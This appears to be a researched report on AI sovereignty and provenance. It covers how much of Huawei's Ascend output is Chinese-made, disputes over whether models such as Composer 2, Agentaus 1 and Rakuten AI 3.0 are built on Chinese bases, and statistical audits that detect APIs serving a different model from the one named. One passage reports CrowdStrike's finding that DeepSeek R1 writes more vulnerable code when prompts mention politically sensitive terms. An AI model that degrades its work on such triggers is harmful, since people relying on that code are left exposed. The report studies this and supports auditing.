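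Taking apart a few processors also cannot show how many contain foreign parts. Two processors with the same model name can contain dies from different foundries, and Bloomberg reported only that TechInsights found foreign components in "at least some" Ascends. Several samples are better than one, but they give a share of total production only if they were chosen at random, and a firm that buys what it can find is not sampling at random. A teardown also cannot show whether the memory was smuggled, because a Samsung stack that a Chinese company bought before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024 is physically the same as one that a smuggler supplied afterwards.

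### What foundries must now ask

Moolenaar wrote that before 2025, a Chinese company or its front could simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packagers to presume that a logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the rule gave them three ways to do so, which rely on an approved designer, an approved packager, or an "authorized" designer who meets set criteria. Packagers' evidence is useful because they can see whether HBM goes in beside the die.

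According to Warren's letter, the presumption did not itself require a licence. It relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate measure that the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025. A foundry might then have concluded that it could again ship to an unvetted intermediary in a third country. Moolenaar, a Republican, raised the same ambiguity as Warren, a Democrat, but added that, to his knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept to the rule.

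According to Morrison Foerster, the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 went further by narrowing the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. TSMC could previously clear certain Chinese designs by checking their computing power itself, but it can no longer do so for affected customers. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence. Its guidance also calls for closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders through subsidiaries in Europe or Japan.

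The controls also burden honest customers. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, notes that the affected processes are a decade old and that chips for phones, televisions and cars are at risk. An approved list also doesn't remove the incentive to act as a front. In a report summarised by TrendForce, the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned that approved firms might be tempted to order from TSMC on Huawei's behalf. The checks on owners and shipping routes make that harder, but a company with genuine products and an undisclosed customer is still difficult to detect.

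### How many Ascends are Chinese-made

Counting imported dies as domestic overstates what a country's factories can produce. SemiAnalysis put Ascend shipments at about 507,000 in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, but said the figures were misleading because of the TSMC stockpile. The Ascend 910C contains two compute dies. If each processor used one die in 2024 and two in 2025, the shipments would require about 2.1 million dies, or 2.6 million if a fifth of the packages failed. The estimated stockpile was larger than that, so the shipment totals alone cannot prove that SMIC made any of the dies, though it certainly made some.

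According to 3DTested, JP Morgan's analysts counted only dies from Chinese factories and expected Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. 3DTested treats the number of dies as close to the number of processors, but each 910C uses two dies, so the 2025 supply would make at most 325,000 of them, well under half of the shipments SemiAnalysis projected.

Memory has to be separated in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, and it breaks down the 2026 total by where the memory comes from.

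| Processor | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

By this estimate, only 16% of the processors use Chinese HBM. Counting the 950PR raises the share with Chinese memory to about two thirds, but that chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) treats a reported plan to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 as a possible sign of self-sufficiency. If Epoch AI is right, the 910C is poor evidence of self-sufficiency, because every 910C made in 2026 uses foreign memory.

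These figures depend on uncertain assumptions. Epoch AI starts with about 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, after allowing for failed packages, which left enough for 280,000 910C chips. If Huawei's share was 70%, the same calculation gives 150,000. The 910C row also includes another 150,000 chips based on an estimate of smuggled memory, which Epoch AI infers from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls highly speculative.

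The stockpiles also do not show that Chinese foundries are incapable. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year, because even millions of Ascend dies a month would need at most 20,000 of the 45,000 or more advanced wafers it can process monthly. SMIC is slow, though. JP Morgan estimates, as reported by Tom's Hardware, that it takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished processors, compared with three for TSMC. Epoch AI expects the foreign HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, output should be better evidence of what China can make, apart from any memory still being smuggled in.

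Policy proposals already depend on where a chip was made. In August 2025 Moolenaar suggested letting China buy AI chips only marginally better than the best it can "domestically produce at scale" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, 2025). Counting the 910C as domestic would raise that limit and let China buy better American chips. In December, during the debate over H200 exports, he wrote that Huawei's flagship appeared to come from Taiwan and South Korea (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). He favours tight controls, so a low estimate of Chinese capacity helps his case, but the teardowns support his claim about the 910C.

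## When a company may call a model its own

A die comes from one foundry, which a teardown can usually identify, but a model can take its starting weights from one developer, its design from another and some of its answers from a third. Companies in Australia, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have presented models as national achievements, and in each case critics said the models contained Chinese work. The critics were right about several of them. But the "Chinese work" ranged from a complete set of weights to some code for running the model, and a company that borrows only the code can still fairly say that it made the model.

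### Degrees of dependence

| What the developer does | What comes from someone else | What "our own model" can truthfully mean |
|---|---|---|
| Renames published weights | Everything | We sell it |
| Fine-tunes them | The design and nearly all the training | We adapted it |
| Continues pretraining | The design and the starting weights | We did part of the training, perhaps most |
| Reuses a component | A tokeniser, or an encoder for images or sound | We trained the rest |
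| Copies an architecture | The design, and perhaps the code | We trained every weight |
| Distils another model's outputs | Some of its behaviour | We trained the weights, but on another model's answers |
| Trains from random weights | Published research | We made it |

A developer can do several of these at once, so the order is only rough.

A company that renames someone else's weights and sells access to them is white-labelling, and only the brand is its own. Fine-tuning adds real work, though usually little compared with the original training. Singapore's national AI programme trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅). It called the result Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. Calling that Singapore's model doesn't mislead people, because the name includes the base model,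 Qwen.

Continued pretraining uses the same kind of learning as the first stage of training, on a large amount of new text. It can change the weights a lot, but the developer still inherits the base model's size and layout.

Borrowing a tokeniser is very different from borrowing an encoder. A tokeniser breaks text into fragments and gives each fragment a number. It is close to a lookup table, and a developer can build one from a few tens of gigabytes of text. An encoder, which turns pictures or sound into something a language model can process, is itself a trained neural network. A company that has borrowed only a tokeniser can still truthfully say "we trained every weight", which it cannot say if it has borrowed an encoder.

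Copying an architecture means using another developer's design but training one's own weights from random numbers. Sarvam AI, an Indian company that received about $11 million worth of subsidised computing, said it had trained its model from scratch. 虎嗅 considers that claim false because the model's configuration showed an attention design and a training method associated with DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory. This evidence doesn't disprove the claim, because DeepSeek published both techniques and anyone may use them. Sarvam's chief executive said that his team admired DeepSeek and learned from it, which is also compatible with training from scratch. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, credits DeepSeek-V3 for the architecture of its own large model, Inkling, in the technical documentation.

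Distillation makes it hard to say whether a model is a company's own, because a student model can start from random weights and still answer much as its teacher does. Developers also combine distillation with borrowed weights. According to 虎嗅, the full name of Alpie, a model that Indian media called India's DeepSeek, is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so its weights began as Alibaba's and its reasoning came from DeepSeek. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

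Few companies explicitly claim to have trained a model from random weights, which is the strongest claim they could make. Most use phrases such as "our model", "developed in Australia" or "Japan's largest", from which readers infer the stronger claim.

### Composer 2

Cursor's launch post of 19 March 2026 attributed Composer 2's gains to the company's first continued pretraining run. Because Cursor had already released Composer 1 and 1.5, a reader who wondered which model the run started from would naturally have guessed an earlier Cursor model.

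Developers found Composer 2's internal identifier in a response from Cursor's API, and 虎嗅 gives it as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Users took "k2p5" to mean K2.5, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training that follows pretraining. In a thread on Cursor's own forum, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user asked the company to confirm or deny the link, and asked why the product did not display the name "Kimi K2.5" as the licence required. The identifier alone could have been a leftover or a joke, but Cursor confirmed the link. eWeek credits users with the discovery, while The Decoder credits Kimi employees who examined the model.

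Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, said it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi from the start. Cursor has about 50,000 enterprise customers and would pass the display clause's revenue threshold if they paid an average of $400 a month. But the licensing complaint was weaker than it looked, because Cursor's commercial licence ran through Fireworks, a company that hosts models for others, and Moonshot called the arrangement authorised. A separate agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so Cursor may not have owed Moonshot any display, though its launch post still did not tell customers about the base model.

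### "Most of the compute was ours"

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president for developer education, put Kimi's share of the compute at roughly 25 per cent. One could argue from his figure that the model is Cursor's because most of the compute was, but each step of that argument needs checking.

Cursor probably supplied most of the compute, though the figure of one quarter for Moonshot's share is imprecise. eWeek reports it as a share of the compute behind the final model, and The Decoder as a share of the pretraining. By eWeek's wording, Cursor used about three times as much compute building on Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot used to make it. Cursor can measure its own compute, but for Moonshot's it needs a number from Moonshot or an estimate, which will depend on whether it includes the earlier Kimi K2 or failed experiments. These choices could raise Moonshot's share to a third or more and still leave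 Cursor the larger contributor.

The next step, that a share of the compute measures a share of the making, is the weakest part of the argument. If it were true, a wasteful developer would own more of its model than an efficient one that got the same result with half the compute. Compute also has different effects at different stages. Pretraining on general text gives a model its language, its facts and much of its general ability, and Cursor's later training improved that ability for code. Kimi K2.5 was already a complete model that people used before Cursor added its three quarters of the compute. Cursor's training adjusted that model's existing weights, so it would have produced nothing usable without Moonshot's quarter.

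Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model, and that remains true even if Cursor could have used another base. The base was one of several strong open models, and according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* the company is now training new models from scratch. Those are fair points about how much Cursor depends on Moonshot in the long run.

Finally, the argument assumes that whoever contributed most may leave the others out, but that depends on what the listener wants to know. Cursor had the right to sell the model and did substantial training on it. But if a customer's employer forbids Chinese models, a contribution of a quarter from Kimi rules the model out just as nine tenths would. Robinson's figure is therefore a good defence against the charge that Composer 2 was Kimi with a new label, but it doesn't justify leaving Kimi out of the launch post.

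### Agentaus 1

The Canberra company Trellis Data released Agentaus 1 in November 2026. Telecompaper's *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia* reports that the company said the model was developed in Australia for business and government and ranked 43rd in the world, without naming the ranking. Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026) reports that the company already held contracts with the Department of Defence and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, and that advertising called the model "sovereign" and "defence grade".

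Doubts appeared on the day of the launch. 凤凰网's *中国一开源，全球都自研* (2026), a scornful report on the Chinese portal Phoenix, says that users ran the model through an online fingerprinting service three times and it matched DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 each time. The repeated result shows only that the tool is consistent, and a statistical test of this kind can confuse a model's parent with another relative.

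The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, ran a more informative test, described in Information Age. Max Balafoutis switched off the model's reasoning mode and web search, set its randomness to zero so that it would give its most probable answer, and asked about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Its answer on Xinjiang was that the internment camps "do not exist" and that the facilities there were vocational training centres. Its first response about the Tiananmen Square massacre was a refusal and an offer to discuss China's economic development, but after more attempts it produced an accurate description of the crackdown. Some of its answers matched DeepSeek's exactly or almost exactly. In the official web application, where users cannot change those settings, Balafoutis did not get DeepSeek's exact wording.

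Trellis did not comment when Information Age asked whether DeepSeek was the foundation model. It said that one of its models reuses DeepSeek's tokeniser, which carries "no weights, no knowledge, no opinions", and that the Agentaus model for national security clients has never used that tokeniser. Trellis also disclosed the tokeniser in the model card, a document describing how a developer trained and tested a model. It published the card in late November, after the launch.

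Trellis is right that developers often reuse tokenisers and that a borrowed one doesn't make a model Chinese. This reuse also makes the tokeniser weaker evidence than Balafoutis suggests when he calls it "strong, though not quite conclusive". Copying a model's weights without its tokeniser is much harder than copying both, because the weights depend on the token numbering used in training. So a model built on DeepSeek would almost certainly have DeepSeek's tokeniser, but a fair number of independent models might have it too, since anyone can copy the tokeniser file without the weights.

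A tokeniser is a table of text fragments, so it cannot explain why Agentaus 1 used DeepSeek's words about Xinjiang. The words could have come from DeepSeek's weights, if Trellis started from them, or from distillation, or from training data that happened to include a lot of DeepSeek's output. Refusals are stock phrases that a student model might easily memorise, so a long matching answer would be better evidence. DeepSeek weights are the most likely explanation for the tokeniser, the wording and the fingerprint together, and Trellis has not denied using them. It could settle the question by letting an outsider compare the two sets of weights.

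The statement about national security clients raises a different problem. If Trellis has several models and supplies those clients with one that ASPI didn't test, ASPI's results are weak evidence about what the Department of Defence uses, and a buyer who reads "Agentaus" on a contract doesn't know which model is meant. After the government banned DeepSeek, Trellis's chief executive, Michael Gately, argued in a company release, AAP's *Trellis Data Urges Australian Government to Invest in Sovereign AI*, that Australia could not always depend on "foreign AI that we neither control nor fully trust". A customer persuaded by that argument would want to know where the weights came from.

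### Rakuten AI 3.0 and what licences require

Rakuten, the Japanese internet group, released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026, two days before Composer 2. The announcement, Rakuten (2026), calls it "Japan's largest high-performance AI model", with roughly 700 billion parameters. It says the company developed the model by "leveraging the best from the open source community", but does not name anyone in that community. GENIAC, a government programme that supports Japanese AI development, paid part of the training cost.

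Within hours, 虎嗅 reports, developers opened the model's configuration file and found its type given as "deepseek_v3". Software uses that entry to choose which design to load, so by itself it shows only a copied architecture. Rakuten's model card also lists the same size as DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active for each token, but a developer who copied the design and kept its settings would get the same numbers. The licence files are stronger evidence. According to 虎嗅, Rakuten had replaced DeepSeek's MIT licence in the upload with its own Apache 2.0 licence, and after complaints it added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. That is hard to reconcile with training from random weights, so Rakuten probably started from DeepSeek's weights.

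The MIT licence requires only that anyone who passes on a copy of the work, or a substantial portion of it, include the original copyright notice and the text of the licence. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, an unsigned online guide, argues that fine-tuned weights derive from the original, so the notice must be included with them and deleting it was a violation. Courts have barely considered whether copyright protects model weights, so "violation" is a little too confident. But the obligation is clear from the licence's wording, and Rakuten evidently accepted it in the end.

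Rakuten was free to license its own changes under Apache 2.0, but it had to keep DeepSeek's notice. DeepSeek put its updated V3 under the MIT licence in March 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reported. Using an older version would not have helped Rakuten, because DeepSeek's earlier model licence was stricter. Its text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to supply the licence, mark the files they changed, keep the attribution notices and pass on DeepSeek's restrictions on how people may use the model. A company that replaced that licence with Apache 2.0 would have removed both the attribution and the use restrictions.

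A missing notice also misleads people who build on the model. Apache 2.0 has its own attribution rules, so a start-up that built on Rakuten's model during those first days could have followed every term it saw and credited Rakuten without learning that DeepSeek was involved.

Still, licences are a poor substitute for disclosure. The MIT licence's notice requirement doesn't apply to a company that only offers a model through an API, and Kimi K2.5's display clause applies only to large companies. Distillation copies no weights, so the teacher's software licence usually doesn't require the student's developer to credit the teacher, although the teacher's API terms may forbid distillation. None of these licences requires a company to state how much of the training it did itself, so Trellis can comply fully with DeepSeek's MIT licence without answering ASPI's question.

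### HUMAIN's M3

HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced an Arabic model in September 2026. The announcement, which GDN Online carried, says HUMAIN commissioned the model and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, delivered it. It also says the model belongs to the "MiniMax-M3 lineage", has 428 billion parameters and received further pretraining on more than one trillion tokens of Arabic text. HUMAIN plans to release the weights under MiniMax's licence. In *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*, Dou quotes the same sentence about lineage from HUMAIN's website.

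That is most of what a buyer needs to know. Using the word "delivered" is unusually frank, because it suggests that MiniMax did much of the further training as well as supplying the base model. The model's name, humain-m3, also keeps the "M3".

According to 虎嗅, HUMAIN first presented the model on 2 September as a "100% Saudi Model", commenters noticed that its size matched MiniMax M3's exactly, and Sultan Alfaifi, who had posted the claim, then clarified that MiniMax's model was the base. HUMAIN therefore made a false claim about the model's lineage and an accurate one within a day or two. Customers and journalists will later find the accurate claim in the announcement, but anyone who saw only the slogan was as badly informed as a reader of Cursor's post.

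HUMAIN had a home-grown alternative in ALLaM 34B, which it released in 2025 and said it trained from scratch in Saudi Arabia. A year later, it chose a Chinese base model more than twelve times as large for its flagship.

### South Korea's rule

South Korea had to decide officially what counts as a country's own model, because public support depended on it. In June 2025 the government launched its national foundation model project to build sovereign AI and reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government initially selected five teams.

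Critics then accused at least three of them of using Chinese open models. According to 虎嗅, the image and sound encoders in Naver's model resembled those of Alibaba's Qwen, SK Telecom's code for running its model resembled DeepSeek's, and Upstage had copied some components from the Chinese developer Zhipu without removing all of Zhipu's copyright marks.

Those are three degrees of dependence, and treating them as one made the dispute more confusing. Code for running a model is weak evidence of who trained it, since any developer who wants a model to work with standard software will write something similar or copy it. Upstage publicly showed its training logs to answer the suspicion that it had also taken weights. Naver's case was different because an encoder contains trained weights. Naver defended the encoder as a proven outside module attached to a core it had built itself.

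In January 2026 the science ministry said that a team could use open-source technology but had to at least initialise its model's weights and train them itself. It dropped two of the five teams, Naver's for failing that condition and NC AI for its scores. SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research stayed in.

The rule was hard on Naver, whose borrowed encoder was a small part of the whole system, but it fits its purpose. A government that wants engineers who can build a foundation model learns little about that ability from a team that attaches someone else's trained parts. The rule is also easier to check than one based on shares, because training records can show whether weights began as random numbers. Requiring a model to be "mostly Korean" would have led to the same dispute about compute as Composer 2.

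Independence was only the entry condition. *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존* (정, 2026) reports that Motif Technologies, a start-up, joined through an extra call for teams. The ministry eliminated it on 18 August. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the scores: SK Telecom 70.6, Upstage 69.9, LG 69.0 and Motif 65.8. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' ratings for 25. Originality was not a separate criterion, though the experts may have considered it. Motif had the best benchmark score but came last with both experts and users. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected, and that the ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days.

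The ministry planned to choose two final teams in early 2027. But Nam reports that by the end of September it was reviewing whether to hold the last evaluation and considering a separate project for frontier models. The ministry said it had not decided to end the existing project.

### Whether any foreign base defeats sovereignty

A foreign base does not always rule out calling a model sovereign, because governments want at least three different things when they ask for a sovereign model. Some people would extend Korea's rule to every model described as sovereign, but that would be too strict.

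One standard for a sovereign model is that no foreign government can cut off access to it. Australians lost access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after a directive from Washington, according to *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (The Strategist, ASPI, 2026). Beijing cannot cut off access to weights already stored on a server in Canberra, so by this standard a fine-tuned DeepSeek model on Australian hardware is more sovereign than a subscription to the best American model.

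Another is the ability to keep producing new models. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* points out that developers replace their models every few months, so access to one model does not guarantee access to its successor. The article is about Anthropic, but the point also applies to open weights. A country that builds on DeepSeek can keep its current version indefinitely, but DeepSeek can stop publishing new ones, and the country would then need people who know how to train a model from random weights to replace it. Korea's rule protects the ability to train such a replacement.

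Governments also want a model whose behaviour they can trust, and running a foreign base model on local servers doesn't fix problems in its behaviour. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that DeepSeek's R1 model was 50 per cent more likely to write vulnerable code when a prompt contained terms politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet or Uyghurs, according to the news agency AAP. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described this as the model's loyalty to the Communist Party. The experiment doesn't show that anybody intended this, and it could be a side effect of training a model to avoid those subjects, but a hospital running the code would have the same vulnerabilities either way. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research that found country-of-origin labels can hide a model's upstream dependencies and the behaviour it inherits.

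Whether further training removes such habits has to be tested case by case. Even a model trained from random weights may pick up some of the same answers if its developer distils DeepSeek's outputs.

If any foreign input defeated sovereignty, Korea's own project would also fail that test, because its ministry promised the surviving teams more Nvidia B200 GPUs (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*). One can reply that a GPU, unlike a model, doesn't pass on behaviour such as how to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. That is true, but it means the objection is to inherited behaviour, not foreignness. The Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) goes further and rejects treating sovereignty as a yes-or-no question. It assesses a country's position across 103 AI capabilities.

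A seller can honestly call a locally hosted model with a foreign base sovereign in one sense, though not in another, if it discloses the base. Without that disclosure, buyers cannot apply their own rules. Australia banned DeepSeek on federal government devices in 2025 over national security concerns. If the main worry is data reaching China, a derivative on Australian servers may be acceptable, and Trellis promises that users' data stays in the country. If the worry is what the weights might do, the derivative is nearly as objectionable as the original. Officials cannot decide whether the reasons for the ban apply to a derivative unless they know it is one. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, already tells company boards to manage foreign control of AI vendors as a risk, according to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD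 says*, but a wholly Australian-owned vendor can still supply a foreign model.

Lineage also matters to public funding, though not always in the same way. When Rakuten (2025) announced its selection for GENIAC, it described a project to develop a Japanese language model, and a well-tuned DeepSeek derivative might be a sensible way to do that. The Korean project was paying for the ability to train models, so a derivative would have been a waste of its money. Japanese taxpayers could not judge whether they had funded a derivative or the ability to train from an announcement that thanked the open-source community.

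*'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Australian technology companies urged a Senate committee to favour local AI suppliers, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. Such a preference would give sellers a considerable advantage in a tender if their models counted as "Australian". If officials relied on the seller's description alone, they would disadvantage bidders who had paid to train a model from random weights and bidders who had fine-tuned a foreign model and said so.

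## Whether the model that answers is the model named

A company can publish a model's weights, accurately report its base model and training, and still use another company's model to answer some customers. Its claim about which model it serves would then be false, even though its claim about lineage was true. Inspecting the published weights would not reveal the substitution.

### Claude's answers under Kimi's name

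On 10 September 2026 Anthropic accused two Chinese developers of answering customers' requests with a model other than the one named. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot, which makes Kimi, silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The great majority went to Opus, one of the more capable Claude models. That is about 56 requests per account, no more than an ordinary user might send, which is presumably the reason for using so many accounts.

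DeepSeek's systems allegedly checked incoming requests for strings that identify outside coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, tagged the customers using them, and sent some of those customers' requests to Opus. Anthropic does not say how many requests were sent. Its figure of 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days covers everything it attributes to DeepSeek, including answers collected for distillation. If the account is right, someone who typed a question into DeepSeek's ordinary chat window probably got an answer from DeepSeek's own model.

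Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi replayed its own customers' conversations through Claude to make training data, but found no sign that Xiaomi showed those customers Claude's answers. Their data reached a third party, as Moonshot's customers' data allegedly did, but the model they had chosen answered them.

Anthropic expresses high confidence about which companies were responsible. Its published evidence on the relaying consists of counts, which outsiders cannot check, and short descriptions of particular customers. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought they were using Kimi when they asked for an analysis of footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another, whose requests came through DeepSeek, exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic published no request logs, account records or network addresses for these two cases, although for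 a dating-app fraud in the same document it listed domains and a server address that others can look up.

Anthropic can see the requests it receives and the answers it returns, but Moonshot's software controls what appears on a customer's screen. Later messages in a conversation could show that the customer saw Claude's answer, since chat services usually resend the earlier exchange with each new message, and a customer who replies to an answer must have seen it. Anthropic does not say whether it relied on such messages. It also admits that it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the rerouting, which fits poorly with its flat statement that they "thought they were using a Kimi model".

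Anthropic competes with Moonshot and DeepSeek, the companies it accuses, and gains if customers conclude that cheaper rivals depend on Claude. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. China's commerce ministry had called American accusations about distillation groundless, but that was before Anthropic published its claim about relayed requests.

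The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan (2026), who covered the story on 22 September in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, wrote that the regulator had summoned all seven companies that Anthropic named and questioned staff at those two. At that point it had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of by far the largest distillation campaign, was not the focus. That suggests the regulator cared about customers' data leaving China and thought the relaying plausible enough to look into, though an open inquiry does not establish that it happened.

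Even if every figure is correct, nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's service came from Claude. As 林 points out, measuring that dependence requires knowing what share of all requests was relayed, and Anthropic can count only the requests that reached it. Thirty thousand requests a day could be a small experiment or a substantial part of one product.

### Cheaper models behind the same name

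Most accusations of this kind involve a seller trying to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it model substitution when a provider covertly uses a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting the practice, describes the typical substitute as an older or smaller model from the same family, or a model from another family.

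A host can also run the named model in a compressed form. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run, usually with some loss of quality. Mild quantization is ordinary practice, and a customer who knows about it has no reason to complain. But hosts often don't mention it, and a heavily compressed model can be noticeably worse than the original.

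The riskiest sellers are probably unofficial resellers, sometimes called shadow APIs. They sell access to models such as GPT or Gemini without the developer's approval, often in countries the developer doesn't serve. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports a test by the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research laboratory. A model sold as "Gemini-2.5" through a proxy scored 37 per cent on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, while the model offered under that name through Google's own API scored 83.82 per cent. Compression or unusual settings could hardly explain a 47-point gap, so the proxy was very likely serving a much weaker model.

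*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited resellers in two ways. It used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that helps identify the model behind an endpoint (the address to which customers' software sends requests), and a statistical test that compared a reseller's answers with the official service's. The statistical test covered three resellers, eight model configurations and four benchmarks. At one reseller, both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed from the official ones on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and the fingerprints also suggested that the models were not the ones named. A false alarm is less likely when the two methods agree, because both would have to be wrong at once.

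A reseller can also supply the right model but mislead customers about who it is. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax, the developer behind HUMAIN's Arabic model, ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect customers' exchanges as training data. Customers may well have got the Claude model they paid for, so checking the model's identity would not have revealed that a competing developer was reading their exchanges.

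### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model picks each token at random from probabilities it calculates, so the same question can produce a different answer each time, and one strange answer doesn't prove that a different model wrote it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead uses a standard statistical approach, testing whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Later audits, including the one of shadow APIs, have used this test.

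The auditor starts by running the published weights on a machine they trust and collecting about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. They then collect the same number from the service, with the same settings. Next they compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token. This gives three averages: the similarity among the reference answers, the similarity among the service's answers, and the similarity between the two groups. The test statistic, an estimate of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

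similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between them.

Suppose two answers from the reference weights typically match at 8 positions out of 50. If the service runs the same model, its answers will also match each other, and match the reference answers, at about 8 positions, so the result is about 8 + 8 − 16 = 0. If the service's answers match each other at 11 positions but match the reference answers at only 7, the result is 8 + 11 − 14 = 5.

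To judge whether 5 is large, the auditor draws two fresh sets of answers from the reference weights, calculates the statistic for them, and repeats this a thousand times. The results show how much two sets can differ by chance when the model is the same. If fewer than one in twenty of them are 5 or more, the service fails the test.

In trials with alterations the researchers made themselves, the test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker against a 16-bit copy of the model, the mildest form of compression they tried. It usually detected further training, even after 42 steps, and even when they trained the model on computer code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but about 75 per cent of swaps within the Llama family, which matters because a host trying to cut costs would choose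 a smaller model from the same family.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies, in the summer of 2024. They accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights as genuine, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven failed, including four at Perplexity and three at Amazon Bedrock. In the Perplexity samples they printed, the model completed a passage about a book of film interviews with the same publisher and year all three times, while the completions from Meta's weights varied. The output of Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

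Perplexity may still have been serving the named model. The researchers had requested a standard level of randomness, and a host that ignored the request and used a lower one would fail the test even with genuine weights. Only two of the nine companies disclosed anything that would alter the answers, and one of them was Together, which mentioned quantization and passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that Together learned of the work only when it became public. The released code and data let others repeat the analysis. The 35 per cent failure rate comes from tests of four Llama models in one summer, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how many services substitute models now.

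Later researchers have tried to tell a changed model from changed settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit for gateways, services that pass requests on to many models. The audit estimates what share of the answers came from a model other than the one named and flags the gateway if that share looks too high.

| What the host changed | Estimated share from another model | How often the audit flagged it |
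|---|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature, same model | 0.04 | 8% |
| Very different temperature, same model | 0.11 | 30% |
| Temperature zero, same model | 0.30 | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, same model | 0.14 | 61% |
| Different base model for every request | 0.53 | 78% |

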